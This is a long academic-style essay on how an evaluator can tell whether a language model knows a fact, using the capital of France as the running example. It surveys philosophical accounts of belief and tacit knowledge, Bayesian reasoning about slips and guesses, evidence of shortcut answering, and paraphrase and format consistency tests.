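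Those models are now old, and later ones are harder to manipulate. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla report in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted manipulative conversations in all five subject areas tested, though recent models still gave in eventually.

A changed answer is not always a clear sign of instability, because Schwitzgebel's last condition allows for new evidence. The small models that Li and colleagues tested usually named a false capital after reading one false sentence, but a document in the prompt might count as evidence that the capital has changed. A user who simply insists on Nice gives the model much less reason to change its answer, so insistence is the fairer test.

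Block's machine, which finds all its replies in recorded conversations, would have the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France, at least for the hour that its recordings cover. Schwitzgebel accepts this kind of result because his view is concerned with how a system is disposed to behave, not how it works internally. He argues that people care about beliefs because they want to know what others will do, feel and infer. An evaluator who chooses belief\* can therefore ignore the objection that a lookup table could give the same answers.

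This is convenient for anyone who can't see inside the model, as with most commercial assistants. But a disposition also covers questions nobody has asked the model. Internal evidence can still help predict how the model would answer them, even if belief\* is nothing more than behaviour.

### A common cause behind the answers

Martin Davies defines tacit knowledge partly in terms of a system's internal workings. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies this account to language models and distinguishes three grades of knowing a rule.

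A system *conforms* to a rule if its outputs match what the rule describes. Saying that a system conforms to a rule is a weak claim, because the same outputs can match several rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about slit and round pupils. A model that answers "Paris" conforms to the rule that the capital of France is Paris, but also to the rule of naming a country's best-known city.

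A system has *explicit knowledge* of a fact if it stores the fact as a statement and consults it, as a program might with a database entry that reads "Paris is the capital of France". A neural network has no such entry in its parameters. It has *tacit knowledge* of the fact if some structure in the network corresponds to the fact and causes the right behaviour, even though the fact isn't written down anywhere.

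Budding explains Davies's requirements with a toy network that has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". The network is given unfinished sentences about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and completes them all correctly. To have tacit knowledge of where the attractions are, it must meet three constraints.

*Semantic description* means that the inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are ordinary words, so the network easily meets this condition. The descriptions also let us group inputs by the fact they depend on, since several differently worded sentences may all depend on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris.

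The main constraint is *causal systematicity*, which requires a single process inside the network to lead from all the Eiffel Tower sentences to "Paris", and another to lead from all the Brandenburg Gate sentences to "Berlin". A network that had memorised each sentence with its answer would instead use a separate process for each sentence. The two networks could give identical answers, but we could distinguish them by intervening on their internal processes. Changing the shared process would change the answer to every Eiffel Tower sentence, while changing one memorised link would affect only one sentence.

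*Syntactic structure* concerns how a sentence reaches the right process. All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share a property that the network can respond to. For example, they might all activate the same unit. Davies uses "syntactic" to refer to such physical properties, not to grammar.

Davies argued that typical neural networks fail this last constraint. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. "Coffee" produces a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all sentences about coffee, nothing guarantees that the same process will handle them, so the network can't be causally systematic.

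Budding replies that Davies asks for too much. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Budding argues that inputs with similar meanings only need to have similar embeddings, because the model will then process them similarly.

This seems right about Davies's condition but assumes too much about closeness. In a standard language model, the first layer gives a token the same embedding wherever it appears, and context changes it only in later layers. Sentences that name the Eiffel Tower in the same words therefore start with the same embeddings for those words, and the weaker condition matters mainly for sentences that describe the tower differently. But France and Germany are also close in meaning, and a model has to give different answers to questions about their capitals. Closeness can't settle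 which inputs have a process in common, so the case for tacit knowledge depends on interventions. Budding relies on experiments in which editing a stored fact also changed the answers to reworded questions, and calls this evidence preliminary.

For the capital of France, tacit knowledge would mean that one internal process produces "Paris" however the question is worded. Intervening on that process should change the answer for every wording but not change the answers for Germany and Japan. If those answers changed too, the process might be a general shortcut for naming cities rather than an association with France.

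Tacit knowledge is always relative to a pattern of this kind. A model could have tacit knowledge for the various wordings of the question and still fail to use the fact when planning a trip to the French capital. Belief\* would require the model to use the fact in that planning too.

### An internal mark for truth

Davies's constraints concern the route from a question to its answer. An evaluator might also want to know whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that it makes sense to speak of a model's beliefs if it internally tags sentences as true or false and uses those tags in producing its output. Researchers usually look for such tags with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria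 for belief, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the tag to be right about things the model ought to have learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Accuracy alone can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80 percent accurate on common-fact sentences without negations. On sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

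*Coherence* requires the tags to fit together logically. If the tag marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true only if it marks both parts as true. An evaluator can test this without knowing the right answers. But tags that track other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, can also be coherent, so coherence alone can't identify a belief.

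*Uniformity* requires the same kind of tag across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. One reason is that evaluators can't use a method that works only for cities to learn what the model believes about other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model could track truth differently for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the tag. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player. If an intervention changes the tag for "75 is bigger than 50" from true to false, and the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, it was using the tag. For France, a similar test would change the tag for "Paris is the capital of France" and check whether the model sends a tourist who wants to visit the capital somewhere other than Paris.

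The answer "Paris" is very little evidence that a model meets these criteria. They require the model to recognise a true sentence, but the answer shows only that it can produce the missing word. A model could have one ability without the other, just as a person may fail to name the capital of Australia and still recognise "Canberra" as correct.

There is now some evidence that large models meet the criteria fairly well. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that their probes were highly accurate and that altering activations along the directions the probes had found reliably affected behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and they got uniform results by training the probes on varied data. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile to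 do so reliably, and they want researchers to ground these methods in behaviour. The trouble with negated sentences supports their objection. But the use criterion already tests behaviour, so the disagreement is perhaps more about where to start than about what evidence would be convincing.

Hofweber and colleagues take a stricter view, on which a model trained only by pretraining on ordinary text could meet all four criteria and still have no beliefs. They consider the argument that a model knows the capital of France because it can name it, and that whatever knows a fact also believes it. They reply that people can learn facts from a dictionary, or learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. In their view, an internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. It is a mistake to believe that you are the head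 chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained have the job of predicting text, and a false state can do that job perfectly.

Herrmann and Levinstein think a similar argument confuses a system's goal with the way it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth in many areas as a result. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and still say that tracking the truth as a means isn't enough. But they allow that later training that rewards truthful answers may turn a model's states into beliefs.

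On their view, a pretrained model and the chat assistant built from it could produce "Paris" in exactly the same way even if only the assistant believed it. No test of the answer or the process behind it would reveal this difference. The difference may matter to a philosopher of mind, but an evaluator who wants to predict what a model will do can ignore it.

### Whether the model needs the concept of a capital

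Another objection applies to all of these definitions. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what France is and what it means for a city to be a capital. A parrot that says "Paris" when it hears "capital of France" lacks both. Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge typically involves no such concepts, which is one reason some philosophers hesitate to call it knowledge. He sets the issue aside because tacit knowledge can explain a model's behaviour whether or not it counts as knowledge.

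The seriousness of the objection depends on what it takes to have a concept. If it takes the ability to apply the word correctly and draw the right conclusions, a model that handles many cases like Sydney and Amsterdam correctly has the concept of a capital. If it also takes some contact with the world beyond text, no written test could show that a model has the concept. But the objection would then apply to every fact a text-only model has learned, whether the model gets it right every time or only by luck. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model's answers about capitals needs to distinguish between those two cases.

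Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) offers a less demanding notion that can do this. Yetman proposes that a system represents something if an internal state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so lets the system behave robustly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city, but someone who uses it only to mop up spilled milk isn't exploiting that information. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations amount to concepts, beliefs or knowledge.

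Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. If *R* is the internal state, *z* is what it is about, and *H* measures uncertainty, the information is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

The result is zero if *z* never varies, and here it doesn't, because the capital of France is always Paris. An evaluator applying the definition therefore has to ask about many countries and check whether the state changes with the capital, even to show only a thin representation of this one fact.

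Some philosophers think the thinner notion also justifies using the ordinary words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some reason to ascribe knowledge and belief to models, as long as those terms carry few metaphysical commitments, but recommends more caution about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further, arguing that language models meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. If they are right, at least part of the objection from concepts fails, because the model's states would be about France and not only about the word "France".

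An evaluator can test a model without settling this question. The less demanding definition is enough to explain why the model says "Paris" and to predict when it will stop saying so. But meeting that definition doesn't show that the model knows the fact in the sense that a geography teacher does, so the evaluator should report which definition the model met.

The table lists the evidence each definition requires and the least demanding adequate test for the capital-of-France example. It leaves out the definition of knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. That definition matters most when a model answers wrongly.

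| Definition | Evidence required | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity to the rule, or g-knowledge read as assertion | The model gives the right answer | Ask one closed-book question |
| Belief in the basic sense | High confidence in Paris compared with other cities | Compare the model's credence for Paris with its credence for several other cities |
| tb-knowledge | Belief in everything that follows from the fact, and in nothing that contradicts it | No complete test exists; sample many consequences and possible contradictions |
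| p-knowledge | Correct beliefs about most of the relevant consequences | Test a sample of consequences that matter for the intended use |
| j-knowledge | A true belief with a justification | Ask for reasons and check them, or find training text that states the fact |
| v-knowledge | A true belief whose cause aims only at truth | No adequate test exists; removing "France" from the question detects some guesses |
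| Belief\* | A stable pattern of answers and inferences | Ask directly in several conversations, insist on Nice, and set tasks that depend on the capital |
| Tacit knowledge | One internal process behind all the wordings | Intervene on the process, then check reworded questions and other countries |
| Explicit knowledge | A stored statement that the system consults | Inspect the database, if there is one |
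| Belief-like representation | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Train a probe on varied sentences, test it on negations and new subjects, then intervene on what it finds |
| Knowledge that requires concepts | Correct use of "France" and "capital" across many cases | Ask for explanations and judgements about unusual cases; no written test is enough if concepts require contact with the world |

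## Working out how much one correct answer is worth

An evaluator who has chosen a definition of knowing can divide models into those that know the fact in that sense and those that don't. The less often models in the second group would answer "Paris", the stronger that answer is as evidence that a model knows the fact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the answer should change the probability that the model knows it.

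### Bayes' rule for one answer

*P*(holds | correct) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

The left side is the probability that a model holds the fact, given that it answered correctly. The right side has three ingredients:

- *p*, the *prior*, is the probability that the evaluator gave to the model's holding the fact before seeing the answer.
- *s*, the *slip*, is the probability that a model answers wrongly even though it holds the fact.
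- *g*, the *guess*, is the probability that a model answers correctly even though it doesn't hold the fact.

The terms "slip" and "guess" come from educational testing, where examiners allow for pupils who know the material but make a careless mistake, and for pupils who don't know it but tick the right box. A guess in this sense is any right answer reached without knowing the fact, whether by chance or by a shortcut.

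Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.5 and the slip is 0.02. Out of 200 models, 100 hold the fact, and 98 of those answer correctly. If the question offers four options and the other 100 models pick at random, 25 of them will also be right. So 98 of the 123 correct answers come from models that hold the fact, which gives a probability of about 0.80.

Now suppose the question is open-ended, and models that don't hold the fact tend to name the country's best-known city, so 90 of those 100 models say "Paris". Only 98 of the 188 correct answers, or about 0.52, then come from models that hold the fact, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a correct answer. For Canada, the same shortcut gives Toronto, and perhaps 5 of the 100 models without the fact would reach Ottawa some other way. Then 98 of the 103 correct answers, or about 0.95, come from models that hold the fact.

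| Question | Guess | Probability after a correct answer | Probability after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, random guessing | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Capital of France, best-known-city shortcut | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Capital of Canada, best-known-city shortcut | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The French question can still expose a model that gets it wrong, but a capable model will hardly ever do so.

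A correct answer multiplies the evaluator's prior odds that the model knows the fact by (1 − *s*)/*g*. This ratio is about 3.9 for the four-option question, 1.09 for France and 19.6 for Canada.

A prior of 0.5 is far too low for a current assistant, because its training text must have often paired France with Paris. With a prior of 0.99, the answer "Paris" raises the probability that the assistant knows the fact to about 0.991. The evaluator is right to be confident, but nearly all of that confidence comes from what they already knew about the training text.

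The guess parameter, *g*, also depends on how we define holding the fact. If it only means giving the right answer, no model can answer correctly without holding the fact, so *g* is zero and a single "Paris" proves that the model holds it. On a stricter definition, reciting a memorised sentence counts as a guess. This affects the Canada question too, because "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" is also a common sentence. If half of the models without the fact could recite that sentence, *g* would rise to about 0.53, and a correct answer would imply only a 0.65 probability that the model holds the fact.

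Slips can also be more common than 2 percent. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a reasoning trace in which a model asked for the capital of Greece recalls Athens, then compares the sizes of other cities and answers Thessaloniki. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, places the Sydney Opera House in Petersham. With a slip rate of 0.2, a correct answer about France would give a probability of 0.47 that the model knows the fact. This is slightly below the prior, because a model using the shortcut would say "Paris" more reliably than a model that knew the fact but sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

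The slip can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries using only plain statements. The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5 percent of the time, a slip of 0.005. For the same facts, it never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly, a slip of 1.

### Choosing a better question than France

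A good test question has a low slip and a low guess. The France question has a high guess, as an experiment by Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* illustrates. They paired the capitals of 62 countries and US states with a wrong city from the same place. In 42 cases the wrong city was the largest one, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. In the other 20 the wrong city was not a serious competitor, as with Marseille for France. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two cities.

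On the items with a large competing city, GPT-2, the smallest model, preferred the wrong city on average, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, preferred the capital. On the items like France, both preferred the capital. An evaluator who asked only about countries like France could not have told the two models apart, although the larger has over 3,000 times as many parameters.

The evaluator can remedy this by asking about countries whose capital is not their best-known city. To choose countries that suit a particular model, the evaluator can ask it in a separate conversation for the best-known city in each country, and keep those for which it doesn't name the capital. It also helps to leave out countries whose names give the answer away, such as Mexico (Mexico City) and Kuwait (Kuwait City).

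For multiple-choice questions, the wrong options matter as much as the country. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gives rules for choosing them: the country's largest other cities, the capitals of its neighbours, cities with similar spelling, and cities that people commonly mistake for the capital. If a question about Canada includes Toronto as an option, a model that picks well-known cities will do worse than the 25 percent expected from random picking, so a correct answer is worth more than the table suggests. Such options don't help for France, because Paris is better known than any of them. Multiple choice also has a drawback, since facts that models acquired in that format showed up in most other formats only 3 to 42 percent of the time, according to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026).

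Questions about invented countries help estimate the guess parameter. No model can have learned the capital of a country that doesn't exist, so its answer shows how it responds without the fact. If it names a plausible city with high confidence, the evaluator should trust its confident answers about real countries less.

Better questions about other countries don't directly test the French fact, though, which is the one the evaluator wanted to know about. A correct answer about Canada raises the probability that the model holds the Canadian fact to 0.95. It is evidence about France only if holding one fact is correlated with holding the other. Suppose that a model holding the Canadian fact has a 0.9 chance of holding the French one, and a model without it has a 0.1 chance. The correct answer about Canada then raises the probability for France from 0.5 to about 0.86. With no correlation, it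 would stay at 0.5.

One reason to expect a connection is that France and its capital appear together in a huge amount of text, so a model that has learned the less obvious Canadian fact has had at least as much opportunity to learn the French one. But a model that already predicts "Paris" by a shortcut makes few errors on sentences about France, so pretraining may do little to make it store anything more specific. No experiment appears to have measured how large this effect is for capitals, and it may well be small.

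### Evidence that models take shortcuts

The calculation matters only if models actually give correct answers without knowing the facts. Some of the earliest evidence that they do involves people's names. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The second answer casts doubt on whether the contestant knew the first. BERT, the model that Petroni and colleagues had tested, gave these same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

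Poerner and colleagues removed questions from the LAMA test whose wording gave the answer away. Some contained the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Others involved a person whose name BERT associated with the right language, city or country. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2 percent on the original questions and 20.2 percent on those that remained. A variant that received a code for each person or thing in place of the name fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. This suggests that the names, rather than harder questions, probably account for most of BERT's drop.

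Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found that the wording of the question could largely determine which answers a model gave. They built a second test with the same 41 relations in which each possible answer was correct equally often. The larger BERT's precision fell from 30.36 to 16.47 percent. The five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up 52 percent of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered under 8 percent of the questions. When they hid the subject, leaving only a phrase like "was born in", the model's predictions often had much the same distribution as before.

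Capitals are less exposed to this problem, as the LAMA figures for one-to-one relations suggested. A shortcut that works for them has to use the country's name. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied one such shortcut, which is to choose the word that appears most often in the same documents as the subject. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and three smaller models, all trained on a public collection of text whose words the researchers could count.

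When the candidates for each question were limited to the right answers for that relation, choosing the one that appeared in the most documents with the subject was correct about 60 percent of the time. GPT-J did no better. Counting shared documents ignores the relation, so it would give the same city for "capital of France" and "largest port in France" if both questions had the same candidates.

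In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right one did. For example, the model named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the answer was Nokia. The figure rose to 95 percent for facts whose subject and answer almost never appeared together, but nearly any wrong answer would have the higher count in those cases. The link between document counts and accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model that learned facts properly would still do better on those that appeared more often in its training data.

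Kang and Choi illustrate the problem with a model that answers "Toronto" for the capital of Canada because Toronto appears with Canada more often than Ottawa does. They call the example hypothetical, and its counts are illustrative, so it is a good example of a shortcut to test for but not an experimental result. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) later cite it in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* as though a model had given that answer.

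The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained models on invented facts in two kinds of text. One stated each fact outright, in ten templates. The other conveyed it indirectly, for instance by assigning colours to three cities and then giving only the colour of the country's capital, so that the country appeared with the wrong cities as often as with the right one. Llama 3 8B scored 100 percent on plain questions after either kind of training, so a correct answer to a plain question did not help distinguish the two trained models. On multiple-choice questions about the same facts, it scored 98.8 percent after the indirect text and 58.2 percent after the plain statements.

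They also propose a simple test that compares the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" with its probability after "The capital of France is not". For a model that has only learned which words go together, the two should be about equal, and they nearly were after training on the plain statements. Comparing "Paris" with another city in the first sentence is less useful, since a model may prefer "Paris" to "Tokyo" only because "Paris" ends such sentences more often (Katz, 2026, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*).

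Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes an error by GPT-4o to a short phrase in the question that was more common in training text than the full phrase. But *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent effect of names in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When the prompt asked about a fact through a context involving a named person, replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by about one percentage point. The context already pointed to the fact, so these models had less need than BERT to guess from the name. This result and Llama-3.1 405B's preference for true capitals over larger cities suggest that crude shortcuts matter less in bigger and newer models, at least for well-known facts.

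### Separating recall from shortcuts

Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM for sorting a model's predictions by how the model probably reached them. It applies three criteria:

1. **Fact completion.** The prediction must be the right type of thing, such as a place name when the prompt calls for a place.
2. **Confidence.** The same prediction must be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt.
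3. **No dependence on shortcuts.** The prediction must not be one that the model would make from part of the prompt alone, and the subject must be well known enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

For the third criterion, they look for overlap between the subject and the answer, ask the model which places it associates with a person's name, and replace the subject with a word such as "it" or "she" to see if the answer stays the same. They estimate how well known a subject is from its Wikipedia page views. The criteria lead to four scenarios, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL.

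| Scenario | Criteria met | Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | None | "Nara also enjoyed success in" | "the" |
| Guesswork | Fact completion only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | "Russia" (the answer is Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Fact completion and confidence | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" | "Canada" (the person is invented) |
| Exact fact recall | All three, and the answer is correct | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | "Singapore" |

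Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 items from CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study how models store facts. Earlier work had treated these items as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. The PRISM filters marked 510 of them as likely to rest on shortcuts: 335 on the wording of the prompt, 155 on a person's name and 20 on both. About 365 items had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact, and the filters had marked 172 of these. They had also marked 338 of the 816 items that the researchers counted as having better-known subjects. The other 478, or 40 percent of the 1,209 supposedly known facts, may have been exact recall.

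40 percent is low as an estimate of *P*(holds | correct), but the filters can err in both directions. They detect whether a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it, so a filter for best-known cities would mark France for every model, including those that hold the fact. The filters also miss some shortcuts, and they could not identify guesswork in CounterFact at all, because the dataset has only one wording per fact.

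When the researchers asked GPT-2 XL about invented subjects, it made 1,771 confident predictions that the filters didn't account for. More than half of these, 938, named the country or region whose capital was supposedly an invented town. The researchers suspect that the model based these answers on how the town's name sounded. These questions are the reverse of asking for the capital of France, but the result shows that a model can have shortcuts for capitals that nobody has thought to filter out.

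GPT-2 XL is also a small model from 2019. Using the same source of facts and similar criteria, Saynova and colleagues found 191 facts that it appeared to recall exactly, compared with 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B. The 40 percent figure should not be applied to current assistants, which have far more parameters and training text.

### When a second correct answer counts

An evaluator who is unsure after one correct answer will naturally ask again. If a model gets two four-option questions about the same fact right, and each has a ratio of 3.9, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 15 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. But this is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a model without the fact is no more likely to get the second question right because it got the first one right. In general, for a model that doesn't hold the fact,

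*P*(both correct) = *P*(first correct) × *P*(second correct | first correct)

If whatever produced the first correct answer is certain to produce the second, the last term is 1. The second answer then adds no evidence, and the probability stays at about 0.80.

Simple multiplication can mislead when a model is asked about France in ten different wordings. If the chance of guessing correctly is 0.9 each time, ten independent correct answers would raise the probability that the model knows the capital from 0.5 to 0.70. But a model that names the best-known city will say "Paris" all ten times, so the probability is still about 0.52. GPT-2 XL gave consistent answers even about people who don't exist. In the PRISM data, Ukraine was among its top three predictions for the citizenship of the invented "Serok Nuvrome" in six wordings.

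Wrong answers can share a cause too. The model that Jang and colleagues trained on plain statements failed on all 300 facts when tested in the list wording. These failures had one cause, the unfamiliar wording, since the model could produce nearly all of the same capitals when asked in the familiar wording. They are therefore not 300 separate pieces of evidence that it had not learned the capitals.

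Questions about different countries are more independent than rewordings of one question, but a model can still answer them using the same shortcut. The best-known-city rule gives the wrong answer for both Canada and Australia, but correct answers to both are weaker evidence against the rule than they seem. Both countries are standard examples of capitals that people get wrong, so a model could have learned the two exceptions from the same trivia pages and still use the rule everywhere else. Tanzania, whose capital is Dodoma and whose largest city is Dar es Salaam, would probably be a better second question than Australia because fewer such pages mention it.

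## Asking about the same fact in other words, formats and languages

To test the French fact as well as those about Canada and Tanzania, an evaluator can ask for the capital of France in many ways. This can reveal that the model has only memorised a sentence, but not that it is naming each country's best-known city.

### A set of questions about France

A *question format* is the kind of task a question sets, such as giving an open-ended answer or judging a statement true or false. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) wrote ten wordings for each of six formats. The table adapts their examples, with wrong options that are harder to rule out.

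| Format | Example | Right answer | Score from guessing | Prompts for ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Paris | 0 | 10 |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris | 0 | 10 |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris | 0 | 10 |
| Multiple choice | Which city is the capital of France: Lyon, Brussels, Paris or Marseille? | Paris | 0.25 | 40 |
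| Negative choice | Which city is NOT the capital of France: Paris or Lyon? | Lyon | 0.5 | 20 |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | True | 0.5 | 20 |

The last three formats need more prompts because the evaluator must vary the position of the right answer. If Paris always came first, a model that always picked the first option would get full marks. The evaluator puts Paris in each of the four positions and pairs every true statement with a false one, such as "The capital city of France is Lyon". The evaluator can skip the completion format for chat assistants, since they process an unfinished sentence as a message to reply to.

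Scores also need correcting for guesses. If *a* is the share of right answers and *c* is the share that random guessing would get, the corrected score is

*a*′ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A raw score of 85 percent becomes 0.80 with four options, but only 0.70 for true/false questions.

The evaluator should set a pass mark before seeing any answers. In one experiment, Elhelo and colleagues kept only facts on which a model scored at least 0.75 when producing the answer and at least 0.85 when choosing or judging one.

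Running the whole set for about 20 other countries also helps show whether a failure is specific to France. Suppose a model passes every format for France except the negative one, where it picks Paris. If it also picks the real capital in that format for Germany, Japan and the rest, it is probably answering as if the word "NOT" were absent, and the failure is little evidence about the French fact. If it goes wrong only for France, the problem is more likely to be with that fact.

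### Changing the words

*Paraphrase consistency* means giving the same answer to differently worded questions about the same fact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues measured it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) using ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For each fact, they counted the pairs of wordings for which a model gave the same answer. If a model says "Paris" for four wordings and "Lyon" for a fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, so its consistency is 60 percent.

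BERT-large was the most consistent model tested, at 61 percent, even though it only had to choose among the possible answers for each relation. Its consistency was 92 percent for facts about capitals and 44 percent for facts about ownership. It gave the right answer to the standard wording for 48 percent of facts, but to every wording for only 30 percent.

A consistent answer can still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues also scored a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation, and it was perfectly consistent but only 23 percent accurate. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger when prompted with three different wordings. Consistency is therefore evidence against the model repeating a memorised sentence, but not against it using a shortcut that ignores the wording. Inconsistency is easier to interpret, because a model that answers "Paris" to one wording and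 "Lyon" to another does not have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, that covers both.

Later models still change their answers when the wording changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several versions of Qwen 3. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to the original or that failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Such checks matter for capitals too, because "Where does the government sit?" and "What is the capital?" have the same answer for France but not for the Netherlands, where the government sits in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam.

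GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, in their original wording, and an average of 37.4 percent across the paraphrases. For 29.7 percent of the questions, the outcome changed between wordings, for example from right to wrong or from wrong to no answer, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the averages. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent. The capital-of-France question is much easier than those in SimpleQA, so answers to it should vary far less.

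Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets failures on paraphrases in a similar way. This interpretation is generous, because every extra wording is another chance to guess. If a model had an independent 5 percent chance of guessing right on each of ten wordings, it would get at least one right about 40 percent of the time. To show that a model knows a fact, an evaluator should require right answers to all the wordings, or to a share of them set in advance.

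### Changing the format

Changing the format of a question also changes what the model has to do with the fact. *RankAlign* (2025) cites work in which models rejected their own answers when asked to judge them. A database would not do this, because it would use the same entry for France to answer the question and to check the answer. Elhelo and colleagues followed facts through training to test whether language models work like databases in this respect.

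The researchers used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They tested 105 checkpoints on 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations, including capitals. They counted a fact as available in a format once the model's probability for the right answer, corrected for guessing and averaged over the wordings, was above 0.6. They counted a format as working once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

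If every format draws on the same stored fact, a fact that is available in one format should be available in any other format that works. For a fact *f* and a format *t*, this means

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, other), *E*(*t*))

Here *E*(*f*, *t*) is the checkpoint at which the fact becomes available in format *t*, *E*(*f*, other) is the earliest checkpoint at which it is available in any other format, and *E*(*t*) is the checkpoint at which format *t* starts to work. Suppose a model can answer the open question about France at checkpoint 10, and multiple choice starts to work at checkpoint 15. The model should be able to pick Paris from four options by checkpoint 15.

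The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that the researchers could test. In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, it failed for 50.3 percent. Raising the pass mark from 0.6 to 0.8 hardly changed the smaller model's failure rate. For the larger model, it lowered the rate to 33.5 percent but left about a third fewer pairs to test.

Facts that the model could already produce as an answer carried over to other formats 40 to 90 percent of the time, excluding true/false questions, which started to work very late in training. Facts that it could pick from a list or judge carried over much less often. This makes sense, because recognising "Paris" among four cities takes less knowledge than producing it.

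Some of the failures may have causes other than separate storage. The completion format did worst, with only 32 percent of facts available on time. But "The capital city of France is" can also continue with "a" or "located", which lowers the probability of "Paris" even if the model has stored the fact. A single association that strengthened gradually could also reach the threshold in an easy format before a hard one.

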